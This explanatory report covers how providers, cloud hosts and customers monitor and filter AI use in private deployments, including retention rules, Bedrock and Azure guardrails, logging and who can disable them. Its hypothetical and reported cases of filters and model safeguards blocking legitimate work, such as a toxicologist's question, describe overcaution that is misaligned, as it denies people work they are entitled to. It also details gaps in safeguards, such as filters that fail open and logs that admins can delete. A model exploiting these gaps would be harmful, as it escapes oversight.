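# Customer-run guardrails and provider monitoring in private AI deployments

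## Who can see and stop misuse in a private AI deployment

Companies and governments that handle confidential material often use AI models through private deployments, whose terms or infrastructure limit what the model's developer can see. For example, a bank may want a language model to read loan files, while its lawyers refuse to let another company keep copies. These limits also make it harder for the developer to notice someone using the model to plan an attack. The bank has its own tools, mainly logs and guardrails. A guardrail is a customer-configured filter that checks prompts and outputs and can block, mask or log them.

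A private AI deployment involves four roles. The provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, develops the model. The cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, serves the provider's model on its own infrastructure. The customer is the organisation that deploys the model, and the end user is the person who types prompts into it. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles. For example, OpenAI is both provider and host when a customer calls OpenAI's own API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model).

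### One prompt, from the keyboard to the log

Suppose a bank employee types a question into the bank's internal assistant. The assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models. Because the bank built the assistant, the bank can read the question, store it, tie it to a named person and refuse to pass it on, all before anyone outside the bank has it.

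The request then reaches AWS under the credentials of the bank's account. AWS can save a full record of each request and response in storage the bank owns, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes this log as off by default. Once the bank turns it on, each entry includes the time, the model, the text of the request and response, and the identity that made the call. If the assistant sends every employee's questions under one role, the entry identifies the assistant rather than the employee, so the bank must add its own tag to each request to trace the employee later. The log covers only calls through Bedrock's "bedrock-runtime" endpoint, so it omits any calls the bank's software makes through other endpoints.

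AWS runs the model from a copy that Anthropic delivered. AWS's *Data protection* says that the copy sits in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and that model providers have no access to those accounts, Bedrock's logs, or customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic therefore cannot read, keep or block this question. It can influence the exchange only through how it trained the model and the conditions it set when it let AWS offer the model.

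The answer returns by the same route, and the bank can check it before the employee reads it. If AWS's automated checks detect a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the bank's account and ask for an explanation. It may suspend the bank's access if the bank breaks the terms or does not reply. AWS has no power over the employee, so the bank must find out who typed the question and deal with that person.

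Who can see a customer's data depends on which company operates the model. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own environment and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. For Claude on Azure, however, Microsoft names Anthropic as the operator and the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, even under the option labelled "Hosted on Azure". It also quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, forbids Anthropic's models on Azure because of how the service handles data.

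Product names are a poor guide to which company could read a customer's prompts. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists AWS as the data processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic as the data processor for a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS, so a bank that knows only that it uses "Claude on AWS" cannot tell which company could read its prompts. Google Cloud likewise offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

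### Four protections, and what zero retention does to them

Four separate protections might stop a dangerous request. The first is the model itself, which the provider trains to refuse certain requests. A refusal is returned as an ordinary answer and doesn't have to be logged, so only the requester learns of it unless another system records it.

Real-time classifiers are separate models that score each request or output and can block it. On Azure, these filters do not store the text they process (Agustinmantaras, 2025, *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service*). OpenAI sometimes holds back the start of an answer to a suspect user while it runs extra checks, and if the check fails, the user receives nothing.

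Offline monitoring is the analysis of stored prompts and outputs after the event, often across many requests, to catch misuse that a single exchange would not reveal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts, or disguise a threat as routine research.

The last protection is account enforcement through warnings, limits and bans. When an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. Customers can attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the others. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and a blocked user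 can return under a new account unless the customer prevents it.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider or host keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request. Refusals and real-time classifiers still work, and OpenAI relies more heavily on the classifiers for ZDR customers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes blocking individual suspicious requests from these customers, in addition to the account limits that apply to everyone.

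Zero data retention (ZDR) weakens offline monitoring most, because the provider has no stored text to analyse. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluate each interaction individually. Providers can still act against accounts, though with less evidence, because they can keep classifier scores after the text is gone. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR to enforce its usage policy, and OpenAI can limit a user or a whole organisation once suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold. A provider without the text can count flags, but it cannot reread the flagged requests or search past traffic for a pattern that its classifiers missed at the time.

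Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. Anthropic's exception is much wider. If its automated systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. Anthropic can therefore still do some offline monitoring of conversations that look bad, but this doesn't help it catch a project that someone has split into harmless-looking questions.

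### What OpenAI, Azure and Bedrock keep by default

Before any exemption, the providers' arrangements differ considerably. The table below is based on the current rules of OpenAI and Microsoft and on two AWS documents about Bedrock, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Data retention*. Microsoft's rules for Azure don't include a retention period. The 30-day figure for Azure comes from a Microsoft staff moderator's reply in Lesson's forum thread *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* (2026), which is weaker evidence than the other sources.

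| Service and model | Kept for abuse monitoring | For how long | Who may review it | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, most uses | Logs that may hold prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer where law or protection from harm requires | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Azure, including OpenAI's models | Samples of flagged prompts and outputs that go to human review | Up to 30 days | Authorised Microsoft employees | Microsoft, Lesson |
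| Bedrock, models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | No prompts or outputs | None | Nobody | AWS |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's models other than the gpt-oss family | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | Automated systems at AWS | AWS |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS, including human reviewers | AWS, AWS |

The bank employee's question to Opus 4.8 falls in the third row. The bank has not asked for an exemption, but AWS still retains no text that anyone could examine later. Retention is a recent exception to the light monitoring that is normal for many models on Bedrock. In an earlier version of its abuse-detection document, AWS described a fully automated system with no human review and no stored prompts, though it might share anonymised classifier metrics with providers. Anthropic now requires 30-day retention for Fable 5,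 so a customer that sets Bedrock to retain nothing and calls the model without an exemption gets an error message. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to keep zero data retention.

On Azure, classifiers first rate the severity of harmful text or images. A second system then looks for patterns in the customer's use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether there are signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to trick a model out of its safeguards). Microsoft may send a sample of the flagged material to an AI reviewer, which stores nothing. Human reviewers take over when the AI reviewer is unavailable or its confidence on a complex case is too low. They use secured workstations and need a team manager's approval to open the material. Those reviewing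 deployments in the European Economic Area are located there. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

### How a customer gets an exemption

OpenAI customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) or modified abuse monitoring must ask the sales team, get prior approval and accept additional requirements. Modified abuse monitoring keeps customer content out of abuse logs and human review. ZDR treats abuse logs the same way, but it also stops the main endpoints from saving responses for customers to retrieve later. Modified abuse monitoring leaves such storage features working. Neither option makes every feature private. For example, OpenAI's agents and file-storage endpoints are not eligible for ZDR.

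OpenAI makes customers who are exempt under either arrangement responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for meeting any legal requirements on moderation and reporting. Some customers seek the exemption for reasons that have little to do with secrecy from OpenAI, because anyone who wants OpenAI to store its data outside the United States must first win approval for these same monitoring controls. OpenAI can also withdraw the exemption for particular models if it judges this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity. After giving the customer written notice, it can retain whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it.

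Azure is more selective about who may apply. Any customer can adjust how strict the filters are, but only customers that are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply to switch filters off or modify abuse monitoring. Some advanced models may have tighter conditions. After approval, Microsoft no longer stores prompts for review or has people review them, which the customer can confirm by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false". A volunteer moderator in Lesson's thread described this approval as the only way to get ZDR on Azure.

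On Bedrock, customers set the retention mode themselves, and for many models they don't have to apply for anything. For OpenAI's models, they can ask their AWS account team for full zero data retention (ZDR). For the Fable models, ZDR is available only to customers who qualify for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme.

Microsoft warns that where it performs no human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate." It gives no figures and does not say whether the errors would be missed abuse or false positives (legitimate requests that a filter flags or blocks). Its description of the process suggests both, because human reviewers confirm or correct the software's judgement where that judgement is least certain, and modified monitoring removes this check. Automated checks at the moment of the request may continue, and if they indicate severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft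 may restrict the account. It may also ask the customer to agree to human review again, which suggests that Microsoft does not think the software does as well alone.

### The misuse at issue, and three kinds of misuser

The dispute over whether providers should be able to read customers' prompts is mainly about catastrophic misuse, which means using a model towards mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons and large cyberattacks. An employee who gets the assistant to write an insulting poem or pastes in a client's medical history has also misused it, but neither case is a reason for a provider to insist on reading a bank's prompts. The appendix of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) begins with two similar categories, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offensive cyberoperations. It also lists autonomy, loss of control and harmful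 manipulation, which raise different problems. Catastrophic misuse should be rare, but missing one case could matter enormously. It can also resemble honest work. For example, OpenAI admits that its cyber safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

So when a provider or host monitors less, can the customer's own tools do the job? That depends heavily on who the misuser is.

An outsider with stolen access, such as a criminal who has one of the bank's keys, can send requests that look to the host like the bank's own. The bank is the victim and wants to catch the intruder, and it controls the guardrails and logs that could help detect or stop the misuse. They work only if the bank has switched them on, the stolen key does not bypass them, and someone reviews the logs.

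An insider is an employee, contractor or administrator who misuses access that the customer gave them. The bank is better placed than the host to catch an ordinary employee, because it can link requests to people and the host often cannot. According to Microsoft, Azure's abuse monitoring works at the level of the customer's resource, and a separate feature that scores individual users depends on the customer sending a user code with each call. Administrators are harder for the bank to catch because they may be able to turn off its logs. AWS provides a command that deletes the configuration for Bedrock's invocation log, so a person with permission to use it can stop the bank's record before misusing the model.

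The third misuser is the customer organisation itself, perhaps a front company or a firm whose management has approved the harmful project. The people misusing the model then control every guardrail, log and alert that the customer runs, and they also receive the host's warning emails.

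## What customer-configured filters do, step by step

Amazon Bedrock applies a guardrail only after a customer creates one and attaches it to requests. If the bank's assistant calls Claude without naming a guardrail, and nobody at the bank has made one compulsory, the question goes straight to the model. On Azure, by contrast, Microsoft applies filters to OpenAI's models by default, and the customer decides how far to tighten or loosen them.

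### A request's path through Bedrock Guardrails

Suppose the bank has written a guardrail and its assistant names it in every call. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock first checks the employee's prompt against all the guardrail's policies at once to save time. If the prompt violates any of them, the employee gets a message the bank wrote in advance instead of an answer from the model. If the prompt passes, the model answers and Bedrock checks the answer too. Bedrock then returns the answer unchanged, masks parts of it, or replaces it with the bank's message. If Bedrock blocks the prompt, the bank pays only for the check. Otherwise, it pays for both checks and the model's answer, even if Bedrock blocks that answer.

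These checks don't cover all text. Bedrock skips the reasoning that a model may write before its answer, and guardrails don't work with image generators or with embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. A customer can also tag part of a prompt so that Bedrock checks only that part. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests this for chat applications that need to check what the user typed but not the system instructions, search results or conversation history. Skipping text is reasonable if the company wrote it, but riskier if outsiders can add to it, for example through a document that the assistant retrieves.

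AWS periodically updates the models behind the filters without any action from the customer. A prompt that passes one month might therefore fail the next, even if the bank hasn't changed its settings. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

### What a Bedrock guardrail can look for

A guardrail needs at least one filter, and AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists several kinds. The content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. For each category, the customer chooses a strength of none, low, medium or high.

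The strength setting determines how confident the classifier must be before the filter blocks content, not how severe the content must be. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of one statement that scores high confidence for hate, medium for violence and low for insults. A low-strength filter blocks only high-confidence matches. Medium strength also blocks medium-confidence matches, and high strength blocks everything except text the classifier rates as harmless.

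This could matter a lot for rare, dangerous requests. A crude insult is easy to recognise, so even the weakest setting should stop it. But a carefully worded question about a pathogen might score low in every category, however much harm the answer could do. Raising the strength would catch more such questions but also produce more false positives. The AWS console defaults to medium for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks, according to Turbot, which sells software for managing cloud settings.

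The prompt-attack filter looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override the developer's own. On AWS's Standard tier, it also looks for prompts designed to extract the application's hidden instructions. The same tier extends the harm filters to code, including comments, variable names and strings.

Denied topics let the customer describe a subject, and Bedrock then blocks prompts and answers about it. AWS's example is a banking assistant that should avoid illegal investment advice. This is probably the most useful policy against catastrophic misuse, because the customer can name a subject that AWS's own categories leave out. Word filters are much cruder because they block only exact matches, so a misspelt word can get through. The blocked words come from a ready-made profanity list or from the customer's own list, which AWS suggests could include competitors'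 names.

Sensitive information filters look for personal data such as names, dates of birth and social security numbers. They use a machine-learning model that relies on context, so they can miss some of this data. The customer can add its own patterns, such as the format of the bank's account numbers. Bedrock can block the whole text or mask the sensitive part, for instance by replacing a person's name with the tag {NAME}.

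The other two policies check accuracy. A contextual grounding check compares an answer with the documents it should be based on, and catches answers that add new information or miss the user's question. For automated reasoning checks, the customer writes rules in ordinary language and Bedrock tests whether answers logically comply with them. AWS suggests using these checks to ensure a customer service chatbot recommends only products in the inventory. The checks can also suggest corrections and point out unstated assumptions. Both policies are useful to a bank, but an accurate answer to a dangerous question could pass either of them.

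### Detect mode, and models hosted elsewhere

A customer worried about false positives can start without blocking anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the guardrail takes no action but reports its findings in the trace, the diagnostic data returned with the response. AWS offers this mode for evaluating a guardrail. A customer could also use it to alert a security team while the user still gets an answer, but the customer's own software would have to read the trace and send the alert.

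Customers can also use the filters without a Bedrock model. An AWS function called ApplyGuardrail checks any text sent to it, so a company could use it with a model that runs in its own data centre or on another cloud. Its application would send the prompt to AWS, call the model if the prompt passed, and then send the answer to AWS to be checked as well. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a common interface to many such filters, describes the service in *Bedrock Guardrails* as independent of any particular model.

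One drawback is that AWS receives text it would not otherwise have seen, which may defeat the purpose of hosting the model privately. Another is that the application itself has to enforce the filter's decision, because AWS has no control over a model that runs somewhere else.

### Azure's content filters

Azure's filters also check the prompt and the answer, but they grade how severe the content is. The four main categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and each has the levels safe, low, medium and high. Under violence, for example, Microsoft rates the technical specifications of sporting guns as safe, a request for instructions on attacking someone as medium, and a plan to bomb a hospital as high.

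By default, Azure blocks content of medium severity or above. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can tighten this to include low-severity content or loosen it to block only high-severity content, and can set different levels for prompts and answers. Customers need approval to turn a harm filter off or set it to "annotate only", which labels harmful content without blocking it.

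| Azure filter | Default | What any customer can do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Blocks medium and high severity | Change the threshold, but not turn the filter off |
| Prompt Shield for jailbreaks in the user's prompt | On | Turn it off |
| Prompt Shield for instructions hidden in documents | Off | Turn it on |
| Matches with known text or public code | On | Turn it off, though Microsoft's copyright commitment may require it |
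| Personal data and groundedness (both in preview) | Off | Turn them on |

A customer needs Microsoft's permission to stop filtering violent text, but not to switch off jailbreak detection. This seems backwards for preventing catastrophic misuse, since a determined misuser would probably try to jailbreak the model. Approval is also hard to get. Customers with a Microsoft account team can apply, but Microsoft's configuration document says it is currently impossible to become such a customer.

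Microsoft's newer guardrail documentation also reverses the labels. It calls the low threshold "least restrictive", although that setting flags everything from low severity upwards, and the high threshold "most restrictive", although it flags only the most severe content. An administrator who trusted the labels could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it.

When Azure blocks a prompt, the application receives an error. When it blocks an answer, the application usually receives a code giving the reason instead of the text. If the answer is streamed, the user sees it piece by piece and may have read the beginning before the filter stops the rest.

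Azure's filters also fail open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The response carries an error note, which the customer will notice only if its software checks for it. This keeps a bank's assistant running during a filter outage, but a company worried about weapons-related requests would probably prefer the request to fail.

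Microsoft says the harm filters and the jailbreak shield check only the latest user message in a chat. Earlier messages would normally have been checked when the user sent them, but these checks don't evaluate the conversation as a whole. The shield against hidden instructions works only if the application marks which parts of the prompt are documents. Microsoft estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds.

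On Azure, these filters apply to models that Microsoft sells directly, except for audio models such as Whisper. Microsoft says filtering is unavailable for certain types of model that customers rent through its serverless option. For Claude, Microsoft refers customers to Anthropic's documentation and terms for questions about screening for harmful content. A company that uses both GPT and Claude through Azure therefore can't assume that the same filters cover both.

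### Azure AI Content Safety and custom categories

Microsoft also sells its classifiers as a separate service, Azure AI Content Safety, which can check text and images from any source. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters per text check, so customers must split longer documents. Microsoft trained and tested the main harm classifiers on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

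Customers can add their own categories in two ways. For the standard version, Microsoft asks for a name, a definition and between 50 and 5,000 examples of the content to catch. It uses a language model to expand the examples and then trains a new classifier, which can take several hours. The classifier returns yes or no for each text. The rapid version is for content that has just started to appear. It skips the long training and looks for text or images that resemble known cases.

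A customer could use the standard version to build a category for biological weapons, but this would be awkward. The customer would need at least 50 examples of text to block, which few companies have or would want to store. The standard version also works only in English and allows three categories per user. It accepts 1,000 characters at a time, so it would have to check a long scientific paper in many small pieces and might miss a danger that becomes clear only when the pieces are read together.

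### Google's Model Armor and open-weight classifiers

Google's equivalent service is Model Armor. Other customers download an open-weight safety classifier, a model whose files anyone can run on their own machines. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are examples.

| Tool | Where it runs | What it looks for | How the customer adjusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | Google Cloud, for models hosted there or elsewhere | Hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, prompt attacks, sensitive data, malicious links | Sets the confidence level at which filters act, and minimum settings for a whole organisation |
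| Llama Guard 3 | Wherever the customer runs it | 14 hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons such as chemical and biological ones | Edits the list of categories in the classifier's instructions |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Wherever the customer runs it | Whatever the customer's written policy describes | Rewrites the policy |

Open-weight classifiers suit the most private deployments, because the customer can check its prompts without sending them to anyone else. But the customer has to connect the classifier to its applications, store the results, set up alerts and replace the model when a better one comes out. AWS does much of this for customers on Bedrock.

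### What the tools record

A filter that blocks a request prevents one answer, but the customer needs records to find out who asked and whether the same person tried again in different words. Most of the useful record-keeping is off by default.

On Bedrock, the main record is the invocation log. The bank must set it up separately in each AWS region it uses and store the logs in the same account and region. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, CloudTrail, the audit trail of calls to AWS services, includes guardrail checks only if the customer configures it to record them. The invocation log doesn't cover Bedrock's newer "mantle" endpoint, but AWS records management events for that endpoint by default at no extra cost.

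On Azure, the filter returns its verdicts to the customer's application as annotations, which give the category, the severity and whether Azure blocked the text. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud, which raises security alerts, and Purview, which stores and searches company data, can keep a more lasting record. Each works only for the Azure subscriptions where an administrator has turned it on.

| Record | On by default? | What it contains | Where it goes | Stated by |
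|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock invocation log | No | Prompts, responses, time, model and caller's identity | The customer's own AWS storage | AWS |
| CloudTrail record of guardrail checks | No | Calls to the guardrail | The customer's CloudTrail | AWS |
| CloudTrail management events, "mantle" endpoint | Yes | Management operations | The customer's CloudTrail | AWS |
| Azure annotations | Yes, in current versions of the API | Category, severity and whether Azure blocked the text | The customer's application, which must save them | Microsoft |
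| Defender alerts | No | Detected jailbreaks and prompt attacks | The customer's Defender account | Microsoft |
| Purview | No | Prompts, responses and related metadata | The customer's Purview account | Microsoft |

Everything that a Bedrock guardrail blocks appears in plain text in the invocation log. If a filter stops an employee from sending a client's medical details to the model, a copy of those details remains in the log. AWS tells customers who don't want this to turn off the log, but that would also remove the evidence of who tried to misuse the model, and some customers are legally required to keep records.

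Purview is the broader tool, since it connects prompts with Microsoft's systems for insider risk and legal searches. However, it enforces its data security policies only when the application passes along the signed-in user's identity. Without that identity, auditors can still see the interactions, but the policies don't apply. The integration also doesn't yet support network isolation, so customers who have cut their Azure systems off from the public internet, often those with the most sensitive data, may be unable to use it.

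Alerts go to the customer's own staff. AWS's *Designing Trust and Safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* recommends using CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, to track how often Bedrock rejects requests and send an alert when the number passes a threshold. The customer chooses the threshold and who receives the alert. This would reveal someone who triggers the filter fifty times in an afternoon, but probably not someone who triggers it once. AWS has also published a design for a system that reads the logs, finds calls made without a guardrail and emails a named address, with a limit on repeat emails.

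Sometimes the warning comes from AWS instead. Its abuse reports include a small sample of prompt IDs, and AWS asks the customer to acknowledge the report within 24 hours, investigate, and explain what it found and fixed. AWS advises looking beyond the sample for signs of a wider problem. A customer that never turned on the invocation log will struggle to do this because it may have no record of what the prompts said.

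### Who can change a setting

If each team at the bank configures its own application, a careless developer can leave the guardrail out, so AWS lets the head office impose one. Large AWS customers usually divide their work among many accounts under a single management account, and an administrator there can attach a guardrail to the whole organisation, a division or one account. AWS made this feature generally available in April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026).

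AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains how to set this up. The administrator creates the guardrail in every region where it should apply and saves a numbered version, which the other accounts can't edit. The administrator then gives those accounts permission to use it and attaches a policy that makes it compulsory. By default, AWS refuses to delete a guardrail that is in use this way. A team or the administrator of a single account can still add other guardrails. Bedrock applies them all together and uses the stricter setting where two set the same control, so the additions can't weaken the compulsory guardrail.

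A team can still exclude part of a prompt from the check by leaving it untagged if the policy respects the tags described earlier. AWS recommends a setting of "ignore" to prevent this, but the sample policy in the same tutorial uses "honor", so an administrator who copies it would still allow the exclusion. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends checking everything as the safer default unless the organisation trusts its teams to tag the right text. It also warns that a wrong guardrail identifier in the policy leaves the safeguards unenforced and makes the models unusable. Automated reasoning checks don't work in compulsory guardrails, and including them causes errors.

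The administrator can also exempt particular models, such as those that don't support guardrails and would otherwise return an error. An exemption is easy to forget, though.

On Azure, only a Foundry Account Owner or someone with a higher role can create or edit a guardrail. Someone with broader rights over the subscription can write a policy that sets minimum controls for every model deployment in it. Azure then scans the deployments and marks those that fall short, and someone fixes their settings manually. Microsoft allows exceptions for test systems and for older deployments that can't meet the requirements. AWS's enforcement seems stronger because it applies the guardrail to each request without waiting for anyone to correct a team's settings.

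Azure's rules for overlapping guardrails are also looser. A developer can name a different guardrail in an individual request, and it replaces the deployment's guardrail for that call. The named guardrail must already exist, but it can be a lenient one left over from testing. Similarly, the guardrail on an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, completely replaces the guardrail on the model underneath it. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence filter on the user's request and the final answer, but none on its tool calls. Azure then doesn't check anything the agent sends to its tools or receives from them, even if the model's own guardrail requires those checks.

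All of these controls assume that the administrators are honest, since they can weaken whatever they are able to set.

### A pharmaceutical company's guardrail

In a hypothetical example, a pharmaceutical company's chemists, doctors and marketing staff share one assistant on Bedrock. The security team sets the violence and misconduct filters to medium and the prompt-attack filter to high. It adds a denied topic, described as advice on using toxic substances to hurt people, and a word list with the code names of unannounced drugs. It masks the names and email addresses of trial participants. The team also turns on a grounding check because the assistant often summarises trial reports. It runs the guardrail in detect mode for a few weeks, then switches to blocking and makes the guardrail compulsory for the whole organisation. It also turns on the invocation log.

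A chemist pastes in a report and asks why an approved tablet breaks down in humid storage. Bedrock masks two patients' names and finds no other problems. The model's answer matches the report and reaches the chemist a few seconds later.

Another employee asks how to poison a colleague without getting caught. This clearly fits the denied topic, so the employee sees the company's standard message. The log records the prompt and the identity that made the call. The alerts the company has set up determine whether anyone there reads the prompt that week.

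Then a toxicologist who is writing treatment advice for farm workers asks how a certain class of pesticide damages the nervous system. The guardrail blocks her question because it shares much of its vocabulary with the denied topic, and the filter has only the text to work from. Real filters might handle any of these requests differently, but mistakes of this kind are familiar. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* says that the refusals built into models and into Bedrock itself can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need. It says police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes from crisis care might meet refusals. Microsoft also acknowledges that Azure's default filters can block legitimate prompts, especially ones with personal or sensitive-looking data.

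The company could rewrite the denied topic more narrowly, but this may also let through some requests that it wanted to stop. Or it could relax the rule for toxicologists only. The administrator would then have to give the toxicologists' account a different policy, because the compulsory guardrail would still apply if their application had a more lenient one, and the stricter setting takes precedence. Everyone with access to that account, the people who know most about poisons, would have the weaker filter.

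### The problems that AWS and Microsoft had in mind

AWS's examples for Bedrock Guardrails are a chatbot that should avoid toxic language, a bank that should avoid giving illegal investment advice, and a call centre that wants to remove personal details from transcripts. Microsoft suggests Azure AI Content Safety for online marketplaces, game companies, social messaging platforms, media companies and schools, as well as for AI prompts and answers. These uses mostly address problems of reputation, privacy and everyday content moderation, which most companies will face far more often than someone planning an attack.

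The category lists fit these uses. Bedrock has a separate category for insults and a ready-made list of swear words, but no category for chemical or biological weapons. The closest is probably misconduct, which is much broader. Azure puts weapons under violence, along with bullying and stalking. Its definitions would cover a blunt request for help with killing people, since medium severity includes asking for instructions for a violent act that could cause mass harm. They are a poorer fit for a laboratory method written in neutral scientific language, which may not mention violence.

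Cyberattacks fit the filter categories even less well. The prompt-attack filters on both services look for attempts to manipulate the model, and a direct request for help breaking into a power company's network isn't one. Azure's filter for computer code looks for matches with public code, which is mainly a copyright concern. Microsoft lists chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks first among its frontier risks, but the filters that Azure customers can configure have no separate category for either.

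## The case for leaving monitoring to the customer

The case for customer monitoring rests mainly on who may read the prompts, who understands them and who can act on them, so gaps in customers' filters weaken it less than one might expect. Sunil Agrawal, the security chief of the software company Glean, put the case bluntly in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026), saying that business use of AI "depends solely on customer control of data".

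Monitoring involves several jobs, though, and different companies can do them. Someone has to store the prompts for a while, run the software that looks for misuse, read what it flags, and deal with the person responsible. A bank could let Anthropic's software look for misuse but insist that only the bank's own staff read the flagged prompts. Customers have a much stronger case for keeping and reading the text themselves than for having providers stop looking for misuse.

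### Confidential material

Laws and contracts restrict who may see some of what employees type into an assistant, such as a bank's unannounced mergers, a hospital's patient records or a law firm's client secrets. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that after the company began keeping prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, many customers, especially in regulated industries, said the person who reviews a flagged conversation "needs to be one of their own". These customers already have staff trained and cleared to read privileged legal papers, non-public information and drug-safety reports.

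Lawyers probably have the most to lose. Legal privilege lets clients withhold communications with their lawyers from courts and investigators, but only while those communications stay confidential. WilmerHale's *Protecting Legal Professional Privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers the law of England and Wales, warns that even accidental disclosure to a third party can destroy privilege. The firm recommends getting a contractual promise that an AI platform will not retain or train on client documents before giving it any to review.

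Companies that build products on these models have made their own promises to customers about data. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, warned its customers that Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 data differs from the commitments in their existing agreements. Harvey's *Extended AI Features* lists the model as one that lacks zero data retention (ZDR), allows human review and does not comply with HIPAA, the US law on patient data. Harvey therefore made the model optional.

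Securosis, a security research firm, made a similar complaint about Bedrock. Regulated companies had chosen Bedrock because the model's developer could not see their prompts, but when Fable 5 launched there in June 2026, they had to share prompts with Anthropic to use it. Securosis pointed out that they would have to amend data agreements, update the list of companies that process customers' data, and check the legal basis for each use. AWS now keeps and reviews this traffic itself, which addresses part of the complaint.

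The privilege argument looks weaker in the United States. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* compares an AI provider to the translators, court reporters and document-review firms that lawyers already trust with client material. It argues that sharing material with a vendor doesn't waive privilege if the vendor has a duty of confidentiality and isn't an adversary in the case. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it can cite several trial court rulings, including *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which held that giving material to an AI tool doesn't by itself waive the protection for work prepared for litigation.

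The best-known ruling against an AI user, *United States v. Heppner*, involved a criminal defendant who had used a consumer account without his lawyers' involvement. jdblecher's *Privileged by Design* points out that the court looked at the platform's own policy when it considered whether he could expect confidentiality. A law firm with a commercial contract is in a better position. Still, none of the rulings Anthropic cites comes from an appeals court. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court approved uploads of confidential material where a contract bars the provider from keeping it beyond what the service requires. It is unclear whether 30 days of safety monitoring meets that condition, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably still ask for ZDR.

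But even if the lawyers are right about the risk, they mostly object to people reading the text and companies keeping it. Under ZDR, software still analyses each prompt before discarding it. If automated processing alone destroyed privilege, lawyers couldn't use a hosted model, because the model must process a prompt to answer it.

Some large customers accept this distinction. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that customers objected to who did the review, not to the review itself. It quotes Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, on the arrangement that banks helped Anthropic design: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements of the original retention rule from the security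 chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, although Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish.

### Telling a toxicologist from a poisoner

When a guardrail blocks a toxicologist's honest question about a pesticide, her employer can check her reasons in a few minutes by looking at her project or calling her manager. A reviewer at Anthropic or Microsoft would see only a question about nerve damage and perhaps a company name.

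Providers' own safeguards make mistakes of this kind. When Fable 5 detects a risky question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it can hand it to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, reports Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions, with settings cautious enough to catch some harmless requests. A drug company's chemists would presumably trigger the safeguard more often than most people. Forrester complains that Anthropic alone decides how sensitive it is, so customers depend on a control they cannot adjust.

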